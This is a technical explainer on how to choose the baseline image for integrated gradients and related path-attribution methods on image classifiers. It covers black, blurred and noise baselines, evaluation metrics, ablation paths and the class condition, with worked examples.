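# Choosing the baseline image for path-based attribution on image classifiers

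## How path attribution works and what the baseline does in it

Path attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network, and on an image classifier they give each pixel a score for how much it raised or lowered the output for some class. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the best-known of these methods, integrated gradients (IG), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They tried it on photographs and on retinal scans, where a doctor might want to know which part of the image led to a diagnosis. All path attribution methods compare the image with a second image, the baseline, and the scores depend on which baseline the user picks. The default is usually a black image, but researchers have proposed many others and have not agreed on which is best.

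### The classifier and its output

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number, a logit, for each class it can recognise. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, typically have 1,000 classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. With three classes and logits of 8, 5 and 2, the probabilities are about 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002.

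An explanation concerns one class at a time, the target class, which is usually the one with the highest probability. F(x) is the classifier's output for the target class on the image x. That output can be the probability, as in the 2017 paper, or the logit, as in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). The choice matters for some advice about baselines, because an output of zero means the classifier has ruled the class out only if the output is a probability. A logit of zero has no fixed meaning, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

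Path attribution produces an attribution map, an array of the same shape as the image with a signed score for each colour channel of each pixel. Adding the channel scores gives one score per pixel. Published pictures of these maps often don't show the sign. For example, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the online journal Distill, plots the absolute value of each pixel's summed score and caps the brightest one per cent. Taking the absolute value makes a pixel that counted against the target class look the same as one that counted for it.

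### Saturation, and why a path helps

The simplest way to score a pixel is to take the gradient of F at the image, which is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. This was one of the earliest methods, and it has a well-known flaw, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though f depends only on x.

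This flattening is called saturation, and it is common in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) observed that whole networks saturate on many inputs, which leaves important features with tiny gradients. For example, if a classifier already gives "goldfinch" a probability close to 1 for a photograph, brightening one feather a little will barely change the output.

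The remedy is to start from an image where the output for the target class is still low, change it gradually into the input, and record along the way which pixels' changes pushed the output up. Formally, a path is a function γ that gives an image γ(α) for every α between 0 and 1, with γ(0) = x', the baseline, and γ(1) = x, the input. The score of pixel i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at γ(α)] × [dγᵢ/dα] dα

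At each point on the path, the method multiplies the output's sensitivity to pixel i by the speed at which pixel i is changing there, and the integral adds up the products. IG uses the straight line γ(α) = x' + α(x − x'), which is a cross-fade from baseline to input. Along a straight line each pixel changes at a constant speed, xᵢ − x'ᵢ, and this speed can come out of the integral:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dα

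So the IG score of a pixel is its difference from the baseline times its average gradient over the cross-fade.

### Completeness

The scores have a useful property called completeness: they sum to F(x) − F(x'). The proof takes a few lines. Let g(α) = F(γ(α)) be the output at each point of the path. By the chain rule,

dg/dα = Σᵢ [∂F/∂xᵢ at γ(α)] × [dγᵢ/dα]

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x'), on the left and the sum of the pixel scores on the right. The argument doesn't require a straight line, so every path between the same two images gives the same total. Sarpong and Commey point out that only the split among the pixels depends on the path.

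Computers approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%. They recommend checking completeness and using more steps if the scores do not add up to roughly F(x) − F(x'). This is a good test of the arithmetic, but it cannot detect a poor baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

An example from Sarpong and Commey shows how much freedom that leaves. Their model outputs F = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ can stand for the brightness of two pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. With a black baseline, (0, 0), the cross-fade passes through the points (α, α). The gradient for the first pixel is x₂, which equals α on the path and averages ½, so that pixel's score is (1 − 0) × ½ = ½. The second pixel gets the same score, and the two sum to 1, the change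 in output from baseline to input.

If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, the first pixel already has its final value, so its score is 0. The gradient for the second pixel is x₁, which equals 1 along the whole path, so its score is 1. The model, the input and the total are unchanged, but the second pixel now gets all of the total instead of half. With a grey baseline of (½, ½), the model's output at the baseline is ¼, which leaves ¾ to divide, and each pixel gets ⅜.

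Changing the path can have the same effect on the attributions as changing the baseline. If the baseline stays black but the path brightens the first pixel fully before changing the second, x₂ and the gradient with respect to x₁ are both 0 while the first pixel changes. The first pixel therefore receives an attribution of 0, and the second receives the full 1.

### What the baseline is for

The baseline x' sets the total attribution divided among the pixels, F(x) − F(x'). It also sets the factor (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) that multiplies each pixel's average gradient, and it determines the in-between images at which the method computes the classifier's gradients.

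Because of that last effect, a path reduces saturation but doesn't remove it. In the Distill article's example, the output for the correct class rises sharply near the baseline and is almost flat for the rest of the path. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) split the path for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, into an unsaturated part and a saturated part, and computed a map from each. The map from the saturated part looked much noisier, and the full IG map was more similar to it than to the unsaturated one. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives an example in which the gradients at α = 0.02, 2% of the way from the baseline to the image, make an excellent explanation by themselves. So many of the gradients that IG averages come from a part of the path where the classifier's output has nearly settled.

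Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by arguing that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. The mathematics of IG comes from the economics problem of sharing a joint cost among several parties, where a party's absence means that it demands nothing. But every pixel in a classifier's input must have some value, so a user who wants to know what a pixel contributed has to choose a value that stands for its absence. The idea that the baseline represents the absence of the features being scored is called missingness.

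Zero is often a bad baseline. The Distill article imagines a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A reading of zero would mean that the patient is dying, not that information is missing. If a patient did have that reading, IG with an all-zero baseline would give blood sugar a score of zero. The problem is more basic for images because, as Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) note in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, nobody has an unambiguous definition of an absent visual feature.

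The axioms behind IG do not determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods have a certain set of desirable properties, including completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that this claim is false as stated, because the economic theorem behind it assumes that costs never fall when demand rises, but a classifier's output can fall when a pixel gets brighter. The paper repairs the claim by adding an axiom, but even the repaired version only concerns what a method should do with a given baseline.

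### The black image

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the black image for object recognition because it is a valid input, people naturally read it as showing nothing, and the classifier's output for it is close to zero. They advise developers to check that the output is close to zero for any baseline. If F(x') is near zero, the scores sum to about F(x) by completeness, and one can read the map as dividing up the output itself, without mentioning the baseline. This reading makes most sense when F is a probability. The class condition is looser, since it requires only that the classifier not assign the baseline to the target class.

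"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline that has a low score and also carries no signal. A low score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is exactly zero. If that photograph were the baseline for explaining an elephant, traces of the altered microscope could appear in the attribution map. A black image and random noise both carry no signal, though the paper suggests that black might give cleaner pictures of edges.

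With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) is zero for any black pixel in the input, so the pixel's score is zero no matter how strongly the classifier depends on it. In the Distill article's example, Inception V4, another ImageNet network, correctly classifies a photograph of a killer whale, but the IG map does not highlight the black parts of the animal. Lundstrom and colleagues make the same point about a blackbird.

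A small change to the two-pixel example makes two baselines disagree about which pixel mattered, even though both pass the near-zero check. Let F = (1 − x₁)x₂, so that the model responds to a dark pixel next to a bright one, and let the input be (0, 1), which gives an output of 1. With a black baseline, the first pixel scores 0 and the second scores 1, although turning the first pixel white would bring the output down to 0. With a white baseline, (1, 1), the first pixel scores 1 and the second scores 0. The model's output is exactly zero for both baselines, and both maps are complete.

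Any single-colour baseline is blind to its own colour in this way, and partly blind to similar colours. As Akhtar and Jalwana observe, a pixel's IG score goes to zero as its difference from the baseline does, so with a black baseline, very dark fur will tend to get too little attribution, as pure black does.

This behaviour is defensible if the baseline really represents absence, because a pixel equal to the baseline is then absent and ought to score zero. Sarpong and Commey list this among the standard axioms. The objection is to treating black as absence in every photograph. That may be reasonable for an empty night sky, but in the killer whale example the black pixels are part of the whale. One response is to use a blurred copy of the input as the baseline, so that the reference colour varies across the image.

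### Gaussian blur

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weight of a neighbour u pixels across and v pixels down follows a bell curve:

g(u, v) = 1/(2πσ²) × exp(−(u² + v²)/(2σ²))

The standard deviation σ is the blur width in pixels. The larger it is, the coarser the detail that disappears. In *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, Lindeberg (2023) found that computing this formula at each pixel position is very accurate once σ exceeds about 1 pixel. Blurred baselines use much wider blurs (the Distill article used σ = 20 in its tests), so this error hardly matters for them.

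The bell curve never reaches zero, so a program has to cut it off. It computes the weights on a finite square grid, called the kernel, and rescales them to sum to 1. The kernel size is the grid's width in pixels. A kernel that reaches 3σ on each side of the centre leaves out very little of the curve's weight.

SciPy, a scientific library for Python, by default enlarges the kernel as σ grows. PyTorch's *gaussian_blur* function takes kernel size and σ as separate settings. If the user gives only a kernel size, the function calculates a matching σ; for a kernel of 31 pixels, σ is 5 and the kernel reaches exactly 3σ. But a user can set σ to 50 and leave the kernel at 31. The kernel then ends 15 pixels from the centre, where the weight is still 96% of its peak. The result is close to a plain average over a 31-by-31 square, with a true standard deviation of about 9 pixels, and raising σ further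 changes almost nothing. Anyone who reads "σ = 50" in a description of such a baseline will think it contains far less of the original image than it does.

### Measuring whether a map is any good

Comparisons of attribution maps often use the deletion and insertion scores, which *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and plots the probability of the target class against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve. If the map gives its highest ranks to the pixels that the classifier relies on, the probability falls early, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts with the pixels hidden and restores them in the same order, so a higher score is better.

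Scoring an attribution map by removing pixels also requires a baseline, because each removed pixel has to be replaced with something. Petsiuk and colleagues chose different replacements for their two scores. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy, because pasting pixels onto a plain background creates sharp outlines that can mislead the classifier, which might mistake an oval patch for a balloon. For deletion, they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but a score that hides pixels by blurring could favour maps made with a blurred baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier pointed out that an image with pixels removed may look unlike anything in the training data, and that the output could drop for that reason alone. They turned to axioms because they could not find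 an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the image.

The pointing game doesn't use altered images. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it to test whether a map can locate an object in a crowded scene. The test checks whether the highest point of the map falls on the object, using a box or outline drawn by people. The score is the share of hits, averaged over object categories. It measures agreement with people about where the object is, which may differ from what the classifier used. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road it is on. A map that correctly highlighted the road would count as a miss.

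## A blurred copy of the input as baseline

The blurred baseline grew out of a method for deleting part of a picture. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest region of an image whose removal would stop a classifier from recognising the object. Their method gives each pixel a mask value between 0 (deleted) and 1 (untouched), and adjusts the mask step by step to minimise

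λ × (total amount deleted) + F(image with the deletions)

The first term keeps the region small, with λ setting the weight on size, and the second lowers the probability of the target class. In a photograph from the class "chocolate sauce", the mask picked out the spoon rather than the jar of sauce. When Fong and Vedaldi edited the image by hand, removing the spoon lowered the probability more than removing the jar, perhaps because the training photographs for that class contain more spoons than jars.

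Deleting a region of an image means replacing it with something else, and Fong and Vedaldi wanted the result to look like a plausible photograph. They considered the average colour, random noise and a Gaussian blur with σ = 10. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) notes that they recommend blur. One reason is that a search for the best mask will exploit any quirk of the network that lowers the output. In one image, with a constant colour as the replacement, the mask added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. Constant colours and noise cause this more easily than blur does because they create sharp colour contrasts. Even so, Fong and Vedaldi had to smooth the mask and shift it randomly to prevent such artefacts.

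Their evidence that blur works better is weak. They used the pointing game on about 20,000 photographs of everyday scenes to test a simple method that hides one patch of the image at a time. The standard version hit the object 44.5% of the time, and a version with blurred patches hit it 45.4% of the time. The blurred patches were also soft-edged circles, so the small gain may not come from the blur.

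### From deletion to baseline

Fong and Vedaldi had already used a fully blurred image as a reference point, measuring each drop in probability against the drop from blurring everything. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the 2020 Distill article by Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, then used that image as a baseline for IG. The article also credits the DeepLIFT paper, which had suggested a blurred copy of the input as a possible reference image. DeepLIFT is an attribution method that passes scores backwards through a network's layers.

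Part of the original argument for blur doesn't apply to IG, because IG doesn't search for a mask and so can't end up with one that exploits artefacts. The idea that a blurred photograph naturally represents missing information still applies, and Sturmfels and colleagues find it intuitive for people. The blurred copy also depends on the input. It keeps the photograph's colours in roughly their original places, whereas a black image is the same for every photograph.

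With a black baseline, the images along the path start black and brighten all over, whereas with a blurred baseline, every image on the path contains all of the coarse content and a fraction α of the fine detail. The blurred picture therefore sharpens gradually, and IG divides up the resulting change in the classifier's output.

### The other baselines in the Distill study

Sturmfels and colleagues compared blur with three other candidates, looking for a baseline without the colour blindness of a black image. They used Inception V4, which classifies more than 80% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, and approximated the integral with 500 steps. They displayed maps for four of the validation images, all classified correctly and with high confidence.

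The most direct remedy is the maximum distance baseline, which moves each colour value to whichever end of its range is farther away. If values run from 0 to 1, then 0.8 becomes 0 and 0.3 becomes 1. Every pixel then differs from the baseline by at least half the range, so no colour is invisible. But the result is a crude negative of the photograph, with much of the original still visible. As Sturmfels and colleagues point out, it fails to represent missing information.

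Another candidate draws each pixel value uniformly at random from the whole range. The last, the Gaussian baseline, adds random noise to the input itself. Its σ is the standard deviation of that noise, not the width of a blur. A random baseline pixel can happen to be close to the input's value, and its score will then be near zero even if the pixel matters to the classifier. Averaging the maps from many random baselines reduces this problem but takes more computation than using a blurred copy, which needs no random draws.

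Noise can also add shapes that were never in the photograph. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) includes a starfish image for which IG with a noise baseline highlighted areas away from the animal. Gaussian blur carries less of this risk, because widening the blur never makes a bright spot brighter or a dark spot darker.

### Why smooth regions score so little

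With a blurred baseline, the first factor in the IG formula, xᵢ − x'ᵢ, is the difference between a pixel and a weighted average of its surroundings. That difference is zero in a flat patch of any colour. It is also zero where brightness changes at a steady rate, as in a clear evening sky, because the brighter pixels on one side cancel the darker ones on the other. IG therefore gives no attribution to smooth regions, rather than to pixels of one particular colour as it does with a single-colour baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues describe this as a bias towards high-frequency information, meaning detail that changes over short distances.

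A pattern of stripes shows how strong the bias is. Let brightness vary across the image as

x(u) = m + A cos(ωu)

where m is the average brightness, A is the amplitude and ω is 2π divided by the period, the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next. Blurring replaces cos(ωu) with the average of cos(ω(u + t)), where t follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. That average is exp(−σ²ω²/2) × cos(ωu), so the stripes stay where they are and only get fainter. Subtracting the blurred copy from the original leaves

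x(u) − x'(u) = A × [1 − exp(−σ²ω²/2)] × cos(ωu)

The factor in square brackets is the share of the amplitude that survives in the difference:

| Blur width σ | Period of 8 pixels | Period of 80 pixels | Period of 300 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 27% | 2% |
| 20 | 100% | 71% | 8% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 89% |

The blur's effect on amplitude depends only on the ratio of σ to the period, which is why 71% appears twice. Half of the amplitude survives when the period is about 5.3 times σ. For the Distill study's σ of 20, that period is about 107 pixels, roughly a third of the width of Inception V4's input images.

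Suppose a classifier's output is linear in the pixels. Stripes with a period of 8 pixels on the left of the image contribute 1 to the output, and stripes with a period of 80 pixels on the right also contribute 1. Against a plain grey baseline at the stripes' average brightness, each set of stripes gets a total score of 1. Against a blurred copy with σ = 2, the fine stripes get about 0.71 and the coarse stripes about 0.01, although the classifier depends on both equally. Widening the blur to σ = 10 raises the scores to about 1 and 0.27.

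Completeness holds in every case. With σ = 2, the other 0.99 from the coarse stripes is included in F(x'), because those stripes are still almost fully visible in the baseline. The map correctly shows what fine detail adds to a picture that already has its coarse content. Whether that counts as a bias depends on what the user wants to know. If they want to know everything that led the classifier to its answer, leaving out the coarse content is a serious omission.

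How much evidence is missing from the map depends on the class. Xu and colleagues gradually sharpened blurred photographs and found that most of the evidence for "Maltese dog" appeared between σ = 3 and σ = 0, while most of the evidence for "steel arch bridge" appeared earlier, between σ = 6 and σ = 3. A map made with a σ = 3 baseline would therefore include most of the evidence for the dog but leave out most of the evidence for the bridge. The classifier might also still recognise the bridge in the baseline, which would violate the class condition. Sturmfels and colleagues did not require their blurred copies to meet this condition.

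For dark objects, a blurred baseline can still be a clear improvement on a black one. With a black baseline, every pixel of a black disc scores zero. If the disc has a radius of 30 pixels and sits on a white background, its centre in a blurred copy has brightness exp(−30²/(2σ²)), on a scale where white is 1. This is about 0.01 for σ = 10 and 0.32 for σ = 20, so with the wider blur the centre can receive a non-negligible score. At either width, pixels just inside the rim differ from the blurred copy by more than 0.5. The black parts of the killer whale could therefore appear in the map, but the method would favour their outlines.

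### What happens when the blur is very wide

Since a wider blur weakens the bias towards fine detail, it is tempting to make σ as large as possible. The bottom row of the table shows the benefit, as even stripes with a period of 300 pixels survive almost intact. But each baseline pixel then averages over so much of the photograph that all of them end up nearly the same colour. If the program fills in the area beyond the image's edges by reflecting the image, they tend to the photograph's average colour. (If it fills that area with black, a very wide blur will drift towards black.)

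At that point the baseline is a single-colour image, and colour blindness returns, now for the input's average colour. If a grey elephant fills most of the frame, the average will be close to elephant grey and much of the animal will score near zero. The baseline also loses its appeal, because it depends on the input only through one colour and no longer looks like a photograph with the detail missing.

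Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, observed something close to this limit. They tested baselines on five tabular datasets, such as credit card transactions and features of spam emails, using IG and three other attribution methods. They found that blurred and constant baselines performed almost identically, and noted that a blurred baseline approaches a constant as the blur gets stronger.

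Their result is probably weak evidence about images, though. The columns of a table have no natural order, so Haug and colleagues blurred each row under 1,000 random orderings of the columns and averaged the results. This mixes each value with values from all over the row, which pushes the baseline towards a constant even when the blur is narrow. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are related, and a moderate blur preserves the layout of the scene.

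### The ablation tests

Four photographs are too few to show which baseline is best, so Sturmfels and colleagues also computed maps for 1,000 correctly classified test images with each baseline. They added a baseline that averages IG over many training images. They then scored each map with a form of the deletion test that uses the logit of the correct class, as a fraction of its original value, instead of the probability. They ran the test once replacing the removed pixels with a mean value and once replacing them with their blurred counterparts, and used a random ranking as a control.

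The training-image and uniform noise baselines beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test removed pixels by blurring them. This is weak support for blur, because the baseline and the test used the same blur. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether uniform noise would do better if noise replaced the removed pixels. Haug and colleagues replaced removed features with random noise in their tests on tabular data, and the uniform baseline often did little or no better than random choice. They suspect that uniform noise poorly matches the distribution of tabular data.

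Neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, so removing them one at a time may not remove much of it. A second test therefore found each map's centre of mass and replaced a whole box around that point. All the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. This is probably because most ImageNet photographs have their subject in the middle, where the centre of mass of random noise also falls.

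Several choices limit what these tests can show. Sturmfels and colleagues describe their values of σ as somewhat arbitrary, and they tried only one blur width. They gave every method 500 samples, although random baselines need more samples than constant ones to converge. Using logits is another weakness because damage that lowers all the logits together can halve the correct class's logit while hardly changing its probability.

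Sturmfels and colleagues also accept the older objection that altered images look unlike the training data, but note that IG has a similar problem, since its in-between images aren't normal photographs. One proposed fix is to remove the top-ranked pixels from all the training images too and retrain the network. But if two features carry the same information and the original network used only the first, a map that correctly highlights the first would do badly, because the retrained network could switch to the second.

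Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline. Baselines are hard to rank because nobody knows the true attribution scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that every feature has an unknown score but only one prediction constrains them all, so infinitely many attribution maps fit.

Judging the maps by eye is also risky. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after changing the brightness of each image's top left corner to encode the correct label. The network classified more than 99% of test images correctly, largely by using the corner. A simple edge detector, which ignores the network, produced a map that traced the digit and looked like a sensible explanation. IG averaged over training images correctly highlighted the corner. Subtracting a blurred copy from an image crudely detects edges,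 so IG with a blurred baseline will tend to draw the outlines of objects even when the network makes little use of them.

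## Ablation paths and why the baseline should be in a different class

If the classifier still recognises the object in a blurred baseline, comparing the baseline with the original cannot fully explain why the original belongs to its class. This problem is especially clear in the method that Sagemüller and Verdier introduced in *Ablation Path Saliency* (2023; first version 2022). The method searches for an order of replacing parts of the image with the baseline that preserves the classifier's answer for as long as possible. If the classifier gives the same answer for the baseline, almost any order achieves this.

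### Masks that grow

To ablate part of an image is to replace it with the baseline. A mask φ assigns each pixel a number from 0 (untouched) to 1 (fully replaced), which is the reverse of Fong and Vedaldi's convention. Pixel i of the resulting image is

(1 − φᵢ)xᵢ + φᵢx'ᵢ

An ablation path is a mask that changes over time, with t running from 0 to 1. Each pixel's mask value must start at 0, end at 1 and never decrease. The average mask value over the image must also equal t. At t = 0.3, for example, the path may have replaced 30% of the pixels completely, or every pixel by 30%. This last rule, called constant area speed, prevents a path from scoring higher just by staying at the original image for longer.

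Ablation paths run from the input to the baseline, the opposite direction to IG. Apart from the direction, IG's cross-fade is the ablation path with φᵢ(t) = t for every pixel.

Fong and Vedaldi's method returns a single mask, whose size depends on the weight λ. An ablation path contains a mask for every size, and each mask includes all the smaller ones, so a user can see roughly when each part of the image is removed and check the classifier's output at any stage.

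### Scoring a path

Sagemüller and Verdier score a path by the classifier's average output along it:

P(φ) = ∫₀¹ F(image at time t) dt

They call this the retaining score. It is high if the path first removes pixels that the classifier doesn't need and leaves the essential ones until last. The dissipating score is high if the output collapses early because the path removes the essential pixels first.

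An example adapted from one that Sundararajan and colleagues used for another purpose shows the difference. Let F = min(x₁, 3x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of two pixels. The baseline is black, and the input is (1, 1), which gives an output of 1. Darkening the first pixel lowers the output immediately, but the second pixel can lose two thirds of its brightness before the output changes.

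The best retaining path darkens the second pixel to ⅓ and then darkens both together, keeping x₁ equal to 3x₂. The output stays at 1 until t = ⅓ and then falls steadily to 0, so P = ⅔. The cross-fade darkens both pixels at the same rate, which gives P = ½. The best dissipating path starts by removing the first pixel, which brings the output to 0 by t = ½ and gives P = ¼.

Another version of the method optimises two paths at once so that they straddle the decision boundary, which separates images the classifier assigns to the target class from those it doesn't. One path stays in the target class for as long as possible, and the other leaves it early. The pair is most informative when the paths are close together, because the few pixels on which they differ are then enough to change the classification.

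These scores are closely related to the insertion and deletion scores. If a path replaces whole pixels one at a time, starting with those that an attribution map ranks lowest, then reversing the path gives the insertion test, so P equals the insertion score for that baseline. If the path starts with the highest-ranked pixels, P equals the deletion score. A method that searches for paths with a high P therefore optimizes for the insertion test, so a good insertion score would be weak evidence that it explains the classifier well.

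### Integrated gradients as the derivative of the score

IG also turns out to be a special case of this framework. Suppose the path changes slightly, from φ to φ + δφ. By the chain rule, the score changes by

δP = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ (x'ᵢ − xᵢ) × [∂F/∂xᵢ at time t] × δφᵢ(t) dt

The factor in front of δφᵢ(t) is the differential of P, and it has one value for each pixel at each moment. On the straight path, where φᵢ(t) = t, its average over time is

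∫₀¹ (x'ᵢ − xᵢ) × ∂F(x + t(x' − x))/∂xᵢ dt = −IGᵢ

Setting α = 1 − t turns the left side into the IG formula with its sign reversed, because φ measures how much of a pixel has been removed.

So a pixel's IG score is the rate at which P falls if that pixel runs slightly ahead of schedule for the whole cross-fade. Because area speed is constant, another pixel then has to run behind. If pixel i runs ahead by a small amount ε and pixel j runs behind by ε, P changes by about ε × (IGⱼ − IGᵢ). (The shifts have to shrink to zero at both ends of the path, but this makes little difference if it happens quickly.) Delaying the pixels with high IG scores therefore improves the cross-fade.

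In the two-pixel example, IG gives the first pixel a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, which correctly indicates that the second pixel should be removed first. But a score of 0 also suggests that the second pixel is irrelevant, even though the output would be 0 without it. The optimised path shows that the classifier can do without two thirds of the second pixel's brightness, but no more. IG gives only the direction of the first improvement to the cross-fade, whereas an ablation path search keeps improving the path.

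### The argument for the class condition

Sagemüller and Verdier assume that F is close to 1 at the input and close to 0 at the baseline. The reason is easiest to see with a classifier that only answers yes (1) or no (0). As long as the path stays in the target class, F is 1, and once it has left, F is 0. If the path crosses the decision boundary once, P is simply the moment at which it crosses. A score of 0.8 means that the path could replace 80% of the image before the classifier changed its mind. (If a path leaves the class and comes back, P is the total time it spends inside.)

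Suppose the baseline is also in the target class. A path that never leaves the class scores 1, the highest possible score. If no path leaves the class, they all score 1, and the score gives no basis for choosing one order of removal over another.

The table illustrates this with values of P for the two-pixel model. The yes-or-no version outputs yes when min(x₁, 3x₂) is at least ½. The light grey baseline, (0.8, 0.8), is still well inside the class.

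| Path | Black baseline, graded output | Black baseline, yes or no | Grey baseline, graded output | Grey baseline, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best retaining path | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Cross-fade | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Best dissipating path | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1 |

P differs across the three paths when the baseline is black, whether the classifier's output is graded or yes-or-no. It is the same for all three when the baseline is grey and the output is yes-or-no.

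The argument is a little weaker for real images, because a path between two members of a class can pass through images outside it. A half-finished mask might create a strange outline that the classifier labels as something else, so different paths could have different scores. But the highest score would still be easy to reach, and the differences would mostly show which masks cause misclassification. A baseline outside the class guarantees that every path crosses the class boundary at least once.

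This argument doesn't carry over directly to IG, because the gradient of a yes-or-no classifier is zero almost everywhere. IG needs a graded output, for which a similar argument follows from completeness. If the output is the same for the input and the baseline, the pixel scores sum to zero, so negative scores must offset any positive ones. Suppose the baseline is another photograph of the same breed of dog, with clearer ears and a less visible muzzle, and the classifier gives the breed a probability of 0.9 in both. IG might give +0.3 to the muzzle and −0.3 to the ears. These scores are a reasonable comparison of the two photographs, but they don't show that the ears counted against the breed.

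### What the condition does and doesn't secure

Completeness holds for any baseline, so the calculation still works when the class condition fails. IG also still satisfies its own axioms. When an input and a baseline differ in a single feature, the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues requires a non-zero score for that feature only if the two have different outputs.

An in-class baseline can still produce a sensible map. With the grey baseline in the table, the graded output falls from 1 to 0.8, and IG gives 0.2 to the first pixel and 0 to the second. It gave them 1 and 0 with the black baseline, so the ranking is the same. But with the grey baseline, IG explains only why the input is a stronger example of the class than the baseline is, and leaves the other 0.8 of the output unexplained.

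The case for a baseline in a different class is therefore strongest when the user wants to know why the classifier chose this class at all. *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) describes IG as a way to find which features led the model to predict A rather than B. It therefore creates the baseline by altering the input step by step so that the network represents it more like a reference image from a different class. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) makes a similar argument: if the baseline always changes the model's output, attribution becomes a search for the features that change its decision. Some researchers have instead proposed a baseline with the same output as the input, which suits a different question.

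The class condition is also a poor substitute for checking the baseline's output. If the original photograph gets a probability of 0.95 for the target class, a blurred copy might get 0.05 for that class and, with 1,000 classes, even less for every other class. The copy would fail the class condition, but IG would still distribute a difference of 0.90 across the pixels. Another baseline might get 0.49 for the target and 0.51 for a rival class. It would pass, but IG would distribute a difference of only 0.46.

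Baselines that only narrowly meet the class condition are used in practice. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses the nearest adversarial example as the baseline for IG. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly to alter the classifier's answer. The nearest one lies just across the decision boundary, where the target class scores only slightly below the top class. This baseline satisfies the class condition but not Sagemüller and Verdier's assumption that F is near 0.

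A classifier can also assign the baseline to a third class with high confidence. Suppose it labels a blurred killer whale "submarine" with a probability of 0.9. The output for "killer whale" is low, so the baseline passes both checks, but the map then shows what makes the picture a whale rather than a submarine. Features that the two share, such as a dark hull-like shape in water, may get little credit. The user may want this comparison if submarines are the likely mistake, but otherwise it is an accident of the blurring. Adversarial Gradient Integration, a method that Wang and colleagues review, makes the comparison explicit by moving the image towards a specified class other than the predicted one.

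Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject choosing a baseline by its output. They want to fix the baseline as the all-zero image and use the model's outputs for it as the reference level. Their main practical reason is that it is almost impossible to work backwards from a desired output to an input. This is a fair objection to requiring an exact output, particularly for the object detectors they study, which produce box coordinates as well as class scores. But the class condition is much weaker, and a user can check it by running the classifier once on a proposed image to see whether the target class scores highest.

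*Integrated Decision Gradients* locates the useful gradients wherever the output changes quickly along the path, whether or not the predicted class changes there, which gives a reason to doubt that crossing a class boundary is what matters. In one example, the logit rises from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path, and the method takes 31 of its 50 samples from that stretch. It also multiplies each gradient by dF/dα, the output's rate of change, so flat stretches contribute nothing. The scores then sum to ∫(dF/dα)² dα instead of F(x) − F(x'), so completeness no longer holds in general. However, this sum is positive whenever the output changes along the path, even if the output returns to its starting value.

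On this view, a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 within the class is more informative than a fall from 0.501 to 0.499 that crosses the boundary. This seems right for graded outputs. The class condition is a convenient way to ensure that the output changes along the path, but it does not measure how much.

### Logits and probabilities

Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so choosing a logit or a probability for F doesn't affect whether a baseline meets the class condition, but it does affect the total that IG divides. Suppose there are only two classes and the input's logits are 8 for the target and 5 for the rival, which gives the target a probability of 0.953.

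| Baseline logits (target, rival) | Class of the baseline | Total to divide, probability | Total to divide, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | Rival | 0.905 | 6 |
| 8, 12 | Rival | 0.935 | 0 |
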